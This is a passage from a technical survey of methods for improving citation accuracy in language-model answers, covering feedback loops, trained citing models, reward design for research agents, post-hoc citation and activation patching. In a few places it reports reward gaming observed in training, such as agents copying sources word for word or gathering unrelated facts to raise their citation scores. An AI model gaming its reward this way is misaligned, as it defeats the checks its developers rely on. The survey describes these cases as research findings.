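EM recall rose by 4.5 points, much more than the 1 point that IFL and A2R each gained after two rounds. The training data may explain this, since every accepted correction had to contain more of the expected answers than the attempt it corrected. AlignScore differs from the evaluator in design and training data, so the citation gain doesn't have the problem that CaLF's experiment revealed.

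But the first attempt is worse than the single answer from CaLF, which uses the same base model, so more than half of the 7.3-point gain in citation F1 only makes up that difference. The final answer is better than CaLF's by 1.4 points on EM recall and 3.2 points on citation F1. The first attempt may be worse because the model has learned that a correction will follow, and because the attempt has a lower threshold to meet.

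The advantage over CaLF held on ELI5, with citation F1 of 76.3 versus 73.1 and claim recall of 21.4 versus 18.4. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because CaLF had no help from a stronger model.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | EM recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.4 | 85.2 |
| No error labels | 38.2 | 79.4 |
| No irrelevance label | 39.9 | 82.1 |
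| GPT-4's overall judgment instead of labels | 40.2 | 81.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 80.6 |
| No gain reward | 42.0 | 81.6 |
| No training on the model's own corrections | 41.1 | 81.5 |

Removing the error labels hurt performance most, bringing both scores close to those of the first attempt. This is some of the best evidence that specific feedback helps, because rewriting without it seems to have achieved little. But *FineRef* doesn't state whether this version still wrote a second answer. If it didn't, the result shows only that making one attempt works less well than making two.

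The irrelevance label affected correctness more than citations, perhaps because a model that recognizes an off-topic passage can use the space for more useful content. The gain reward's effect on EM recall is less certain, because removing the reward lowered EM recall by only 1.4 points, and the full method's EM recall had a standard deviation of 1.5 over three runs.

### Citation rewards in research agents

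Research agents are harder to train to cite well because they choose their own sources. A bad citation can come from poor searching as well as careless writing. Three recent projects reward citations in different ways.

#### DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with eight billion parameters to write long, cited reports. The main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. During training, a language model writes new criteria by comparing several of the agent's reports. For example, if the agent copies sources word for word in some reports to get better citation scores, the language model can add a criterion that penalizes copying. A fixed metric can't be adjusted during training to counter this kind of gaming.

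A smaller reward covers citations. A language model divides the report into claims and gives each claim two scores:

- **Support** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. An uncited claim scores 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does.
- **Relevance** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. An uncited claim scores 1.

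The harmonic mean of the two is the claim's F1. The full reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real search result

A claim with partial support has an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, whereas ALCE's citation recall would give it 0. Less desirably, a report whose citations all exist but support nothing would still earn a reward of 0.4. Because the judge reads all of a claim's sources together, an irrelevant citation next to a good one does not lower the reward.

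Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 training steps. The reward had stopped improving results, and it slowed training dramatically because every report needed many calls to the judge. Citation quality later declined, so they switched it back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000.

They also split one training run into two, one with the citation reward and one without, and found comparable performance. They conclude that the rubric caused the gains. That seems right for the overall scores, but the later decline suggests that citations need some direct reward in a long training run. The agent may learn to cite well early and then gradually stop if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

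Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the agent's citation precision by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0 over the fine-tuned model on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. The overall gain didn't require a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, the average score on four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 59.6 with GPT models as the judge and rubric writer, and to 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was built from.

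#### CaRR

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions with one short answer that take many searches to solve. Rewarding only the right answer lets an agent take shortcuts, such as checking two of a question's ten conditions and guessing. Their method, CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards), has a language model divide each question into single facts. A fact counts only if it meets three conditions:

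- The agent's final response names the people, places or things involved.
- The pages it cites support the fact.
- The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The reward for a correct answer is

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts that count / highest share among the agent's attempts)

Wrong answers get a reward of 0. If an agent gives the right answer and 6 of 10 facts count, while 8 count in its best attempt, the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × (6/8) = 0.925.

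Training with CaRR made the agents better at finding answers. When they had plenty of room to search, average accuracy on four benchmarks was higher with CaRR than with a reward for the right answer alone, by 8.0 points for a model with four billion parameters and 6.0 points for one with 30 billion. On questions that all versions of the larger agent had solved, the version trained on answers alone cited 3.5 pages on average, down from 3.8 before reinforcement learning. The version trained with CaRR cited 4.3 pages, and the number of facts that counted rose from 4.5 to 5.2 out of about 10.

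The details of the reward matter a great deal. These are some of the smaller agent's results on two of the benchmarks:

| Reward | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 14.1 | 46.0 |
| Right answer only | 14.7 | 41.1 |
| CaRR, weight of 0.1 | 13.0 | 46.3 |
| CaRR, weight of 0.3 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| CaRR, weight of 0.5 | 17.0 | 42.4 |
| CaRR, facts need not connect to the answer | 15.1 | 44.0 |
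| CaRR, wrong answers also earn credit for facts | 13.3 | 40.8 |

Without the connection rule, the agent learned to collect facts that met individual conditions but were unrelated to its answer. Giving wrong answers credit for well-cited facts made the agent worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, so the agent can't raise its reward by citing everything.

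However, CaRR doesn't check whether each citation is beside the fact it supports. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so a fact counts even if the citation beside it is wrong. The researchers also didn't test removing only the requirement for cited support, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from citations and how much from checking more of the question. The judge seems reliable enough. It matched a human reviewer on 95.1% of 164 facts, although these came from only ten attempts.

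#### DeepRubric

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, changed how the training questions are made. Instead of taking a question and asking a model what a good answer should contain, they first collect evidence on a topic, break it into smaller questions, and then write both the main question and the rubric from that evidence. The total reward is

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

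With these weights, raising the citation score from 0.5 to 1 is worth as much as raising the rubric score by 0.2.

They started from the same base model as DR Tulu and report the following results. Citation scores come from the scientific literature benchmark, and the average covers three benchmarks.

| Agent | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Citation precision | Citation recall | Average score |
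|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, fine-tuning only | 0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | about 6,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 66.5 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | about 9,700 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| DeepRubric, fine-tuning only | 0 | 83.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| DeepRubric, 75 steps | about 402 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | about 750 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 68.3 |

DR Tulu's citation scores fell by about 2 points between steps 1,000 and 1,900 while its average score rose. This fits the decline that Shao and colleagues noticed while the citation reward was off. DeepRubric kept its citation reward throughout, and neither of its citation scores fell. But its run was much shorter, and all the versions in the main ablation used the same reward weights, so the effect of the citation reward remains unknown.

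Zhu and colleagues also tested their critic on subtle errors, which IFL's critic was not tested on. They took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a year. A judge using the evidence-based rubrics scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and search results. Specific criteria evidently help a judge notice errors, such as a wrong date, that general criteria would miss.

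### Paying once or paying for every answer

Training costs a lot at the start and little afterwards, while a loop costs more with every question.

| Method | Training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| IFL | Critic only | Scoring and one generator call per round |
| A2R | None | Scoring and two generator calls per round, plus one at the end |
| CaLF | 13 hours 51 minutes on one A100 GPU | None |
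| *FineRef* | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Error labels and a second answer, in the same output |
| DeepRubric | About 750 GPU-hours, or $1,700 in total | None |
| DR Tulu | About 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days | None |

Ordinary fine-tuning took Aly and colleagues 1 hour and 2 minutes, so CaLF needed almost 13 extra hours. DeepRubric's budget implies a price of about $2 per GPU-hour, which makes CaLF's extra cost roughly $26. Suppose a feedback loop adds a tenth of a cent to each answer. CaLF would then pay for itself after

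$26 / $0.001 = 26,000 questions

A busy service could reach that number in a day, but an internal tool might never reach it. By the same calculation, DeepRubric would need 1.7 million questions. That comparison makes the agents look worse than they are, though, because their training also taught them to search and write reports. Once trained, an agent can be very cheap to run. Shao and colleagues put the cost of a DR Tulu report at about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's deep research system.

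Training also gets answers to users faster than a loop does. A user of CaLF gets the answer as soon as the model has written it, while a loop has to finish its rounds first. *FineRef* is in between, because the model reads the passages only once but the user has to wait for two answers and the labels.

A loop works with API-only models, and a developer can change the critic or its threshold at any time. A trained model may need retraining when the questions or sources change. Aly and colleagues found that citation F1 on ELI5 was 73.1 after training on ELI5 but 57.3 after training on ASQA. *FineRef* reports a similar drop, from 76.3 to 59.1. The drop on ASQA was much smaller, with models trained on ELI5 scoring 2 to 4 points lower than those trained on ASQA.

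Mistakes by the critic are also more serious in training than in a loop, where a false alarm affects one answer. A model trained on the same mistake can learn a habit that affects every later answer, and switching off the critic won't undo it. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards were not always the best on outside benchmarks, so developers can't rely on the reward to choose which version to release.

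The main experiments in these papers don't compare a trained generator with a prompted loop on the same base model, so it is unclear which gives better citations for the same money. A developer could also use a prompted loop to produce training data for the generator. The loop would run on a few thousand questions with known answers, an independent critic would select the revisions that improved the answers, and the generator would train on those, much as in Constitutional AI.

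## Combining the loop with other attribution methods

IFL and A2R search once and then revise the answer using the same passages. Other attribution methods tie an answer to its sources at different stages. Some improve the search, some change how the generator cites while it writes, and some find sources for a finished text. A critic could help with all of these, but researchers have tested only a few combinations.

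### Retrieval limits what a revision can fix

In the CAGE experiments, ALCE's five passages lacked the answer to more than a third of the ASQA questions. A loop that only rereads such passages has to either give an answer without a proper source or report that the passages don't help.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked where administrators of the UN Development Programme went to school. The search returned passages that share the question's words but not its meaning, such as one about the United Nations International School of Hanoi and another about a school that hosts a Model United Nations conference. ChatGPT answered anyway, listing the Hanoi school, two other institutions and the conference itself, each with a citation. The expected answers include Yale Law School and the University of Auckland.

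A critic could therefore help retrieval most by giving a reason to search again and suggesting what to search for.

### OpenScholar searches again during revision

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system that does this for questions about scientific literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers, divided into blocks of 250 words, and adds results from the Semantic Scholar database and a web search. A reranker then chooses the best passages, with at most three from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, the generator receives ten passages. The loop works as follows:

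1. The generator writes a cited draft.
2. The same model writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a search query.
3. The generator revises the answer for one comment at a time. If the comment has a query, the system searches first and adds the new passages to the prompt.
4. The model checks that every statement in need of a citation has adequate support, and adds citations where they are missing.

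One comment in the paper is that the answer covers only question-answering results and should include results from other kinds of task. IFL's general messages could not have led to a search for those results, because they don't mention the subject of the answer.

All the comments refer to the first draft. Asai and colleagues considered generating new feedback after each revision but decided against it because of the delay. With three comments, an answer takes at least six calls to the generator: one for the draft, one for the comments, three for the revisions and one for the citation check. The citation check doesn't remove sentences that lack support, so an invented claim can remain in the final answer.

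The main test used 100 computer science questions. For each one, experts had listed what a good answer should contain. These lists determine 60% of the correctness score, and general qualities such as length and the use of citations determine the rest.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
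| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved passages | 48.5 | 24.5 | $0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B in OpenScholar | 52.5 | 45.9 | $0.01 |

Asai and colleagues tested the full system with GPT-4o and with an eight-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task. It is better than retrieval alone with both models, but it includes a reranker as well as a loop. They also removed one part at a time with each model.

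| Version | GPT-4o, correctness | GPT-4o, citation F1 | Trained 8B, correctness | Trained 8B, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| No reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| No feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| No citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |

Reranking mattered most for citations. Removing it lowered citation F1 by 17 to 20 points, about twice the drop from removing feedback with GPT-4o. For the smaller model, citations were slightly better without feedback. With only 100 questions, chance could explain much of the feedback results. The rough estimate applied to A2R gives a margin of error of almost 9 points for 100 ASQA questions, although OpenScholar's averages should vary less because its answers are longer.

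The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o benefited from new evidence or from rewriting, because removing the feedback also removes the searches it triggers.

A separate model, AttrScore, measured citation F1, so the generator didn't score its own corrections. But it was the most lenient critic in Goo and colleagues' test, so the true scores may be lower.

More searching can also make answers worse. When Asai and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B more than ten passages without further training, correctness and citation accuracy fell, with citation F1 as low as 10. Their trained model remained stable with up to 20 passages. A loop that keeps adding passages to the prompt therefore needs a generator that can handle them, or a reranker that removes old passages when new ones arrive.

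Experts compared the system's answers with human-written ones on 108 questions. They preferred the system's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used the smaller model, compared with 32% for GPT-4o without retrieval. We can infer little about the citations from these preferences, because in a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage as a reason and only 9% mentioned citations.

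OpenScholar also used a loop to produce training data. Llama 3.1 70B ran the loop on questions generated from paper abstracts, then compared each final answer with its first draft. It chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. The researchers kept the chosen version unless it scored below 4.5 out of 5 for either organization or factual precision and citations. They then trained the smaller model on the answers, comments and revisions. Feedback no longer improved that model's citations, perhaps because it had already learned to write drafts that resemble revised answers. Asai and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was better at acting on feedback.

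These figures come from the November 2024 preprint, and the models are now well behind the best available. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted the paper. Ai2 has since continued the work with DR Tulu, which is trained to decide when to search.

### Better evidence helped more than better feedback

LLM-Augmenter, an older system, allows a cleaner comparison between evidence and feedback. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) introduced it a month before Self-Refine. The system retrieves evidence, adds background on the people and things mentioned, and has ChatGPT write a reply. A program then scores how many words the reply shares with the evidence, a measure called knowledge F1. If the score is too low, the system prompts ChatGPT with "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." ChatGPT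 also criticizes its own replies. The cycle repeats until a reply passes.

LLM-Augmenter doesn't produce numbered citations, so its results concern how well its replies are grounded in the evidence. A component called the policy can choose between searching, writing and sending the reply, but in the ChatGPT experiments it followed fixed rules, searching first and then revising the prompt.

| Evidence | Feedback | Knowledge F1, news conversations | Knowledge F1, customer service |
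|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.7 | 31.3 |
| Retrieved by the system | No | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Retrieved by the system | Yes | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| Supplied with the dataset | No | 57.4 | 45.6 |
| Supplied with the dataset | Yes | 60.8 | 52.8 |

Feedback added 1.4 points on news and 3.3 on customer service when the system used its own search results. Replacing those results with the correct evidence, without any feedback, added 22 points on news and 12 on customer service. Feedback also helped about twice as much when the evidence was correct, which makes sense because making an answer follow a passage more closely is only useful if the passage is relevant.

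However, knowledge F1 both guided the revisions and measured the result, so some of the gain from feedback may come from copying. On customer service, replies written with feedback and retrieved evidence grew from 33 to 45 words, while their BLEU score, which measures phrases shared with human replies, fell from 4.8 to 3.9. The advantage of better evidence is too large for this problem to explain.

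### Models trained to cite while they write

Most systems in this field have the generator insert citations as it writes. An ordinary language model has to learn what a marker such as "[3]" refers to from where the marker appears in the prompt. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker with a single token whose vector is the average of the vectors for all the tokens in document 3, so the token itself represents some of the document's meaning.

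While writing, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be ordinary text or a citation. For a citation, the model turns its current state into a vector z and compares it with the vector c of each document:

P(document i) = exp(cᵢ · z) / Σ exp(cⱼ · z)

The document most similar to z has the highest probability. Training also encourages the model to attend to earlier citation markers when it writes the words that follow them.

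Yu and colleagues tested C2-Cite and several other methods on ALCE with Llama 3 8B. C2-Cite++ is the version trained on their best dataset, and the row above it shows ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Method | ASQA, EM recall | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, claim recall | ELI5, citation F1 | QAMPARI, recall-5 | QAMPARI, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 38.6 | 57.9 | 9.2 | 34.3 | 18.6 | 14.3 |
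| A2R | 38.9 | 42.2 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.2 | 47.1 | 9.0 | 25.8 | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| C2-Cite++ | 48.8 | 75.3 | 10.7 | 54.8 | 13.8 | 29.6 |

With the same training data, the new markers raised citation F1 on ASQA by 28 points. Restoring ordinary markers while keeping the other changes lowered the score from 75.3 to 48.8.

A2R's citation F1 on ASQA was almost 16 points below plain prompting here, although Lee and colleagues had found that the loop improved ChatGPT's citations. One possible reason is that this version didn't use ALCE's metrics for feedback, since Yu and colleagues describe it as self-evaluation. In that case, the result would match the original experiment's control, in which ChatGPT judged its own answers and its citations got worse. Another possible reason is that Llama 3 8B is worse than ChatGPT at acting on feedback. Either way, A2R's gains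 with one model may not carry over to another.

Yu and colleagues also found that better citations don't always come with better answers. Plain prompting had the lowest citation F1 on QAMPARI but found the most correct items. C2-Cite++ doubled the citation score but lost almost 5 points of recall-5. In another test, ordinary fine-tuning on answers with citations produced answers that were less correct than those from fine-tuning without citations. The researchers suspect that citation markers draw the model's attention away from the content. A developer who uses a trained citing model still needs to check correctness separately.

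No experiment in the paper combines C2-Cite with a critic, but adding one could help. C2-Cite++ has a citation recall of 74.4 on ASQA, so about a quarter of its statements lack full support. An entailment model may be well suited to catching these errors, because an average over a whole document probably captures the topic well but single facts poorly. In the lighthouse example, passage E would still look like a good source for the sentence about the museum, because it covers the same tower in the same year.

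If the critic rejected one of C2-Cite's citations, a program could try the document with the second-highest probability before asking for a rewrite. Rewriting might be harder, since C2-Cite was trained to produce an answer in one pass. It would probably need training examples of feedback and revision, like those OpenScholar's smaller model had.

### Finding sources after writing

In post-hoc citation, the model writes an answer first, and the system then looks for sources. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing while writing, testing four methods of each kind on four datasets. All but one of the methods used Llama 3.1 8B. Their measures compare an answer's citations with a list of reference citations. Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the answer, and citation correctness is the harmonic mean of precision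 and recall.

| Dataset | While writing, coverage | While writing, correctness | Post-hoc, coverage | Post-hoc, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Post-hoc citation had higher coverage on all four datasets, but citing while writing was more accurate on FEVER. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most.

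The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions, though. Coverage sounds almost identical to recall, and a recall of 27% would limit the harmonic mean to at most 43%, even with perfect precision. Coverage and recall must differ in a way the definitions don't make clear.

Human judges also favoured post-hoc citation, but by a smaller margin. They found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of the others. They also found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% of post-hoc answers and 41% of the others, and both rates would be unacceptable in medicine or law.

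Adding retrieval had a larger effect than the choice between the two approaches. It raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77% on FEVER, and coverage from 11% to 58% on LongBench-Cite.

#### How RARR revises a finished text

The best-known post-hoc method also changes the text. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used the language model PaLM and Google Search to check and correct the output of other models. The procedure has five steps:

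1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system combines the results.
2. The system retrieves five web pages for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract.
3. For each extract, PaLM decides whether the text and the evidence imply the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites them. The system rejects edits that change too much of the text.
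5. The system selects up to five extracts as a report on the sources.

In one example, a text includes the claim that people switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes when they sleep. PaLM generates a question about how often nostrils switch, and the search finds an article that gives an average of 2 hours. The edit changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and nothing else.

RARR's evaluation rewards such restraint. It measures attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, together with preservation:

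preservation = intent × (1 − characters changed / length of the original)

Intent is 1 if human judges decide that the revision fully keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. The nostril edit takes 7 character changes in a 170-character text, so its preservation score is 1 − 7/170, or 96%. An editor that replaced the text with a retrieved page would have perfect attribution but a preservation score near 0. ALCE's citation metrics don't protect against such copying. A critic loop could easily add the preservation score, since it doesn't need a reference answer.

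RARR could also help with the museum sentence in the lighthouse answer. A loop with five fixed passages can only delete the claim or leave it unsupported. RARR would generate a question about when the tower became a museum and search the web for the answer. If it found a different year, it would correct the sentence, and if it found the same year, it would have a source for the claim.

RARR edits a claim only when it detects a disagreement with the evidence, so a claim would probably stay if the search found nothing about it. RARR also goes through its questions only once and doesn't score the finished text. A critic could check that text and send any sentence that still lacks support back for another search or for removal. It could also avoid some searches by checking the existing passages first.

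#### Post-hoc citation inside a loop

Citation-Enhanced Generation, which both Saxena and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested, comes close to this combination. It writes an answer, retrieves documents for each sentence, and regenerates the answer until the documents support every sentence. The two papers give very different impressions of it. Saxena and colleagues included it among the advanced post-hoc methods in their comparison, where post-hoc citation did well on ALCE. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, its citation F1 on ASQA was only 35.2, compared with 57.9 for plain prompting, and its EM recall was also lower (31.0 compared with 38.6). On QAMPARI, its citation F1 was almost twice as high as plain prompting's, but its recall-5 was much lower (4.2 compared with 18.6). The papers use different citation measures, which may account for part of the conflict.

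OpenScholar's final citation check is better evidence that the two approaches work together. The check adds sources after the revisions, and removing it lowered citation F1 by 9 points with GPT-4o and 4 points with the smaller model. Correctness also fell by about 2 points with both models.

A source found this way can be correct but unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, meaning that it supports the answer but the model did not rely on it. Finding out where the model got its answer takes a different kind of evidence.

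### Evidence from inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for that evidence in the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran the model twice on each. In one run, the prompt included a document with the answer. In the other, it included an irrelevant document. The model was told to cite the document only if it was relevant.

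They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. Call this preference D. The effect of a component is

effect = (D after patching − D in the run to be changed) / (D in the other run − D in the run to be changed)

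An effect of 0 means that the component made no difference, and 1 means that it was enough to reproduce the other run's behaviour.

No single component controlled citing. Early in the process, the model matched a name in the question, such as "Uganda", to the same name in the document. Components in the middle layers passed this match on, and later ones combined it into a decision. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one component rarely brought it back.

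The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences on the decision. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite a document because the names match, through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain the lighthouse museum error, since passage E names the right tower. However, they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate.

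They could also change the model's behaviour. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across the full set of questions, though, strengthening the components increased both good and bad citations, and the best setting was an increase of only 10%.

The method transferred poorly to questions that need several documents. The model at first gave the right answer with exactly the right citations on 4 of 6,808 such questions. Strengthening the components by 30% raised that number to 124, which is still less than 2% of the questions.

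A critic could use the generator's internal values alongside an entailment model to check whether the generator used a passage to write the sentence. A program could then flag citations that seem to rest only on a matching name. Van Dort and Heuss propose using their findings to evaluate faithfulness but haven't tested this, and they studied only one small model. The approach also requires access to the model's internal values, which rules out models available only through an API. For those models, a tool could instead remove a passage and run the model again, though this is slower.

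### A possible pipeline

The following design combines the parts with the best evidence behind them. No experiment described above tests the whole sequence.

| Step | What the system does | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve | Finds passages and keeps the ten best after reranking | Yes. OpenScholar's citations were much worse without reranking |
| 2. Draft | Writes an answer with citations | Yes. Models trained to cite, such as C2-Cite, have been tested without a critic |
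| 3. Check | Uses an entailment model to compare each sentence with its cited passages | Yes, as a source of feedback in A2R |
| 4. Search again | Writes a query for each claim that no passage supports | Partly. OpenScholar searches when its own comments identify missing content, and RARR checks every claim |
| 5. Repair | Moves the citation, corrects the claim or removes it | Yes, but in separate systems such as AtomCite and DCR |
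| 6. Compare | Rejects a revision that loses a supported claim | Partly. OpenScholar compared drafts with revisions, but only to select training data |
| 7. Add missing citations | Finds sources for any factual sentence that still has none | Yes, in OpenScholar |

The first two sentences of the lighthouse answer have adequate support, so their text would stay the same. The program could delete the irrelevant citation to passage D without calling the generator. For the museum sentence, the entailment model would ideally reject passage E, and a check of the other four passages would find nothing better. The system would then search for when the Varnby lighthouse became a museum. If a new passage gave the year as 1994, the generator would correct the date and cite that passage. If the search found nothing, the program would remove the claim.

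The pipeline would still depend on step 3. If the entailment model wrongly accepted passage E, the pipeline would not search again and the error would remain. A false alarm would trigger an unnecessary search, but it wouldn't necessarily damage the answer, because the new passages might confirm the original sentence. The check can therefore be stricter here than in a loop where every flagged error leads to a rewrite.

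Step 4 most needs a controlled test. Researchers could give the same drafts and list of unsupported claims to two versions of the system, one that searches again and one that revises from the original passages. Human judges would then count how many claims each version corrected or deleted, and how many true statements it lost.
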